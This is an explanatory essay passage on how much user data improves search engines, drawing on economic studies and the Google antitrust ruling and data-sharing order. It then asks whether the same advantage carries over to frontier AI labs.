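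More searches do help a search engine, especially with unusual queries. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Tobias Klein and colleagues, 2022) compared Google with Cliqz, a small German search engine. People rated Cliqz's results about as highly as Google's for popular queries, but lower for less popular ones. The researchers then kept Cliqz's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it had, which confirmed that the difference was due to data and not just better engineering.

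Maximilian Schäfer and Geza Sapi studied search logs from Yahoo. They also found that results improved as the engine received more searches for a phrase, and the improvement was much faster when the engine had more data on the people searching. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, learning within users made learning across users more efficient. Similarly, a chatbot's long history with one accountant might help the lab tell whether "that's fine" means the formula was right or the accountant had given up.

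*Search Engines and Data Retention* (Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, 2017) found less benefit from data. It studied search engines that changed how long they kept their logs under pressure from regulators, and found that keeping logs for a shorter time had little measurable effect on search accuracy. This is consistent with the other two studies, because an engine that deletes last year's logs still has this month's, which cover common queries well and are more up to date.

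In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues used a field experiment and Microsoft's search logs to estimate that Google sharing its data with Bing would have only a small effect on the two companies' market shares. More data may improve results for rare queries without changing which search engine most people use.

### The order to share Google's data

An American court has treated this kind of data as important enough to redistribute. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His opinion cites an analysis of 3.7 million different search phrases, of which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collected in 13 months.

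On 2 September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index and some data on users' interactions. The order doesn't cover advertising data, and Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026.

The ruling supports the view that user data gives a search engine an advantage that competitors can't easily buy. Even a competitor with good engineers can't hire people to perform billions of genuine searches and click on what they wanted. But the court was deciding how to restore competition in search, and it made no finding that user data makes general AI models more capable.

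### How far the comparison carries over

Demand for chatbots follows a similar pattern. A few kinds of request are very common, and even a lab with a modest audience receives plenty of them. Many others are so rare that only a company with enormous traffic receives each one often. If user data gives the largest labs an advantage, it should appear in these rare requests, such as those involving unusual professions, uncommon languages or strange combinations of software.

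A language model needs far fewer examples of each rare request than a traditional search engine does, because it can learn general rules. When a search engine learns from clicks that a page answers one query, it learns little about queries with quite different words. Once a language model has learned that a spreadsheet treats a date with no time as midnight, it can write correct formulas for March sales, hospital admissions or train departures, even if nobody has made that exact request before.

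A lab can also replace some user data with generated tasks, such as problems in arithmetic, where the rules don't change. But search results depend on what people want today, and no program can generate the public's real interest in a local election or a newly opened restaurant.

Search engines and frontier AI labs also have different goals. A search engine needs to answer the queries people already bring, so its logs closely match its task. A frontier lab is trying to extend the hardest work its model can do, and most users don't yet ask for that work or can't judge the result. Ten million more people asking for recipes would teach the lab more about recipes but do little to improve the model at harder work.

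Language models have already reduced the need for data in search. Mehta's 2025 opinion describes RankEmbed, a Google ranking system that uses a language model to match queries with pages by meaning. Google trains it on search logs and on scores from paid human raters. A later version needed a hundredth of the data earlier ranking systems had used and gave better results.
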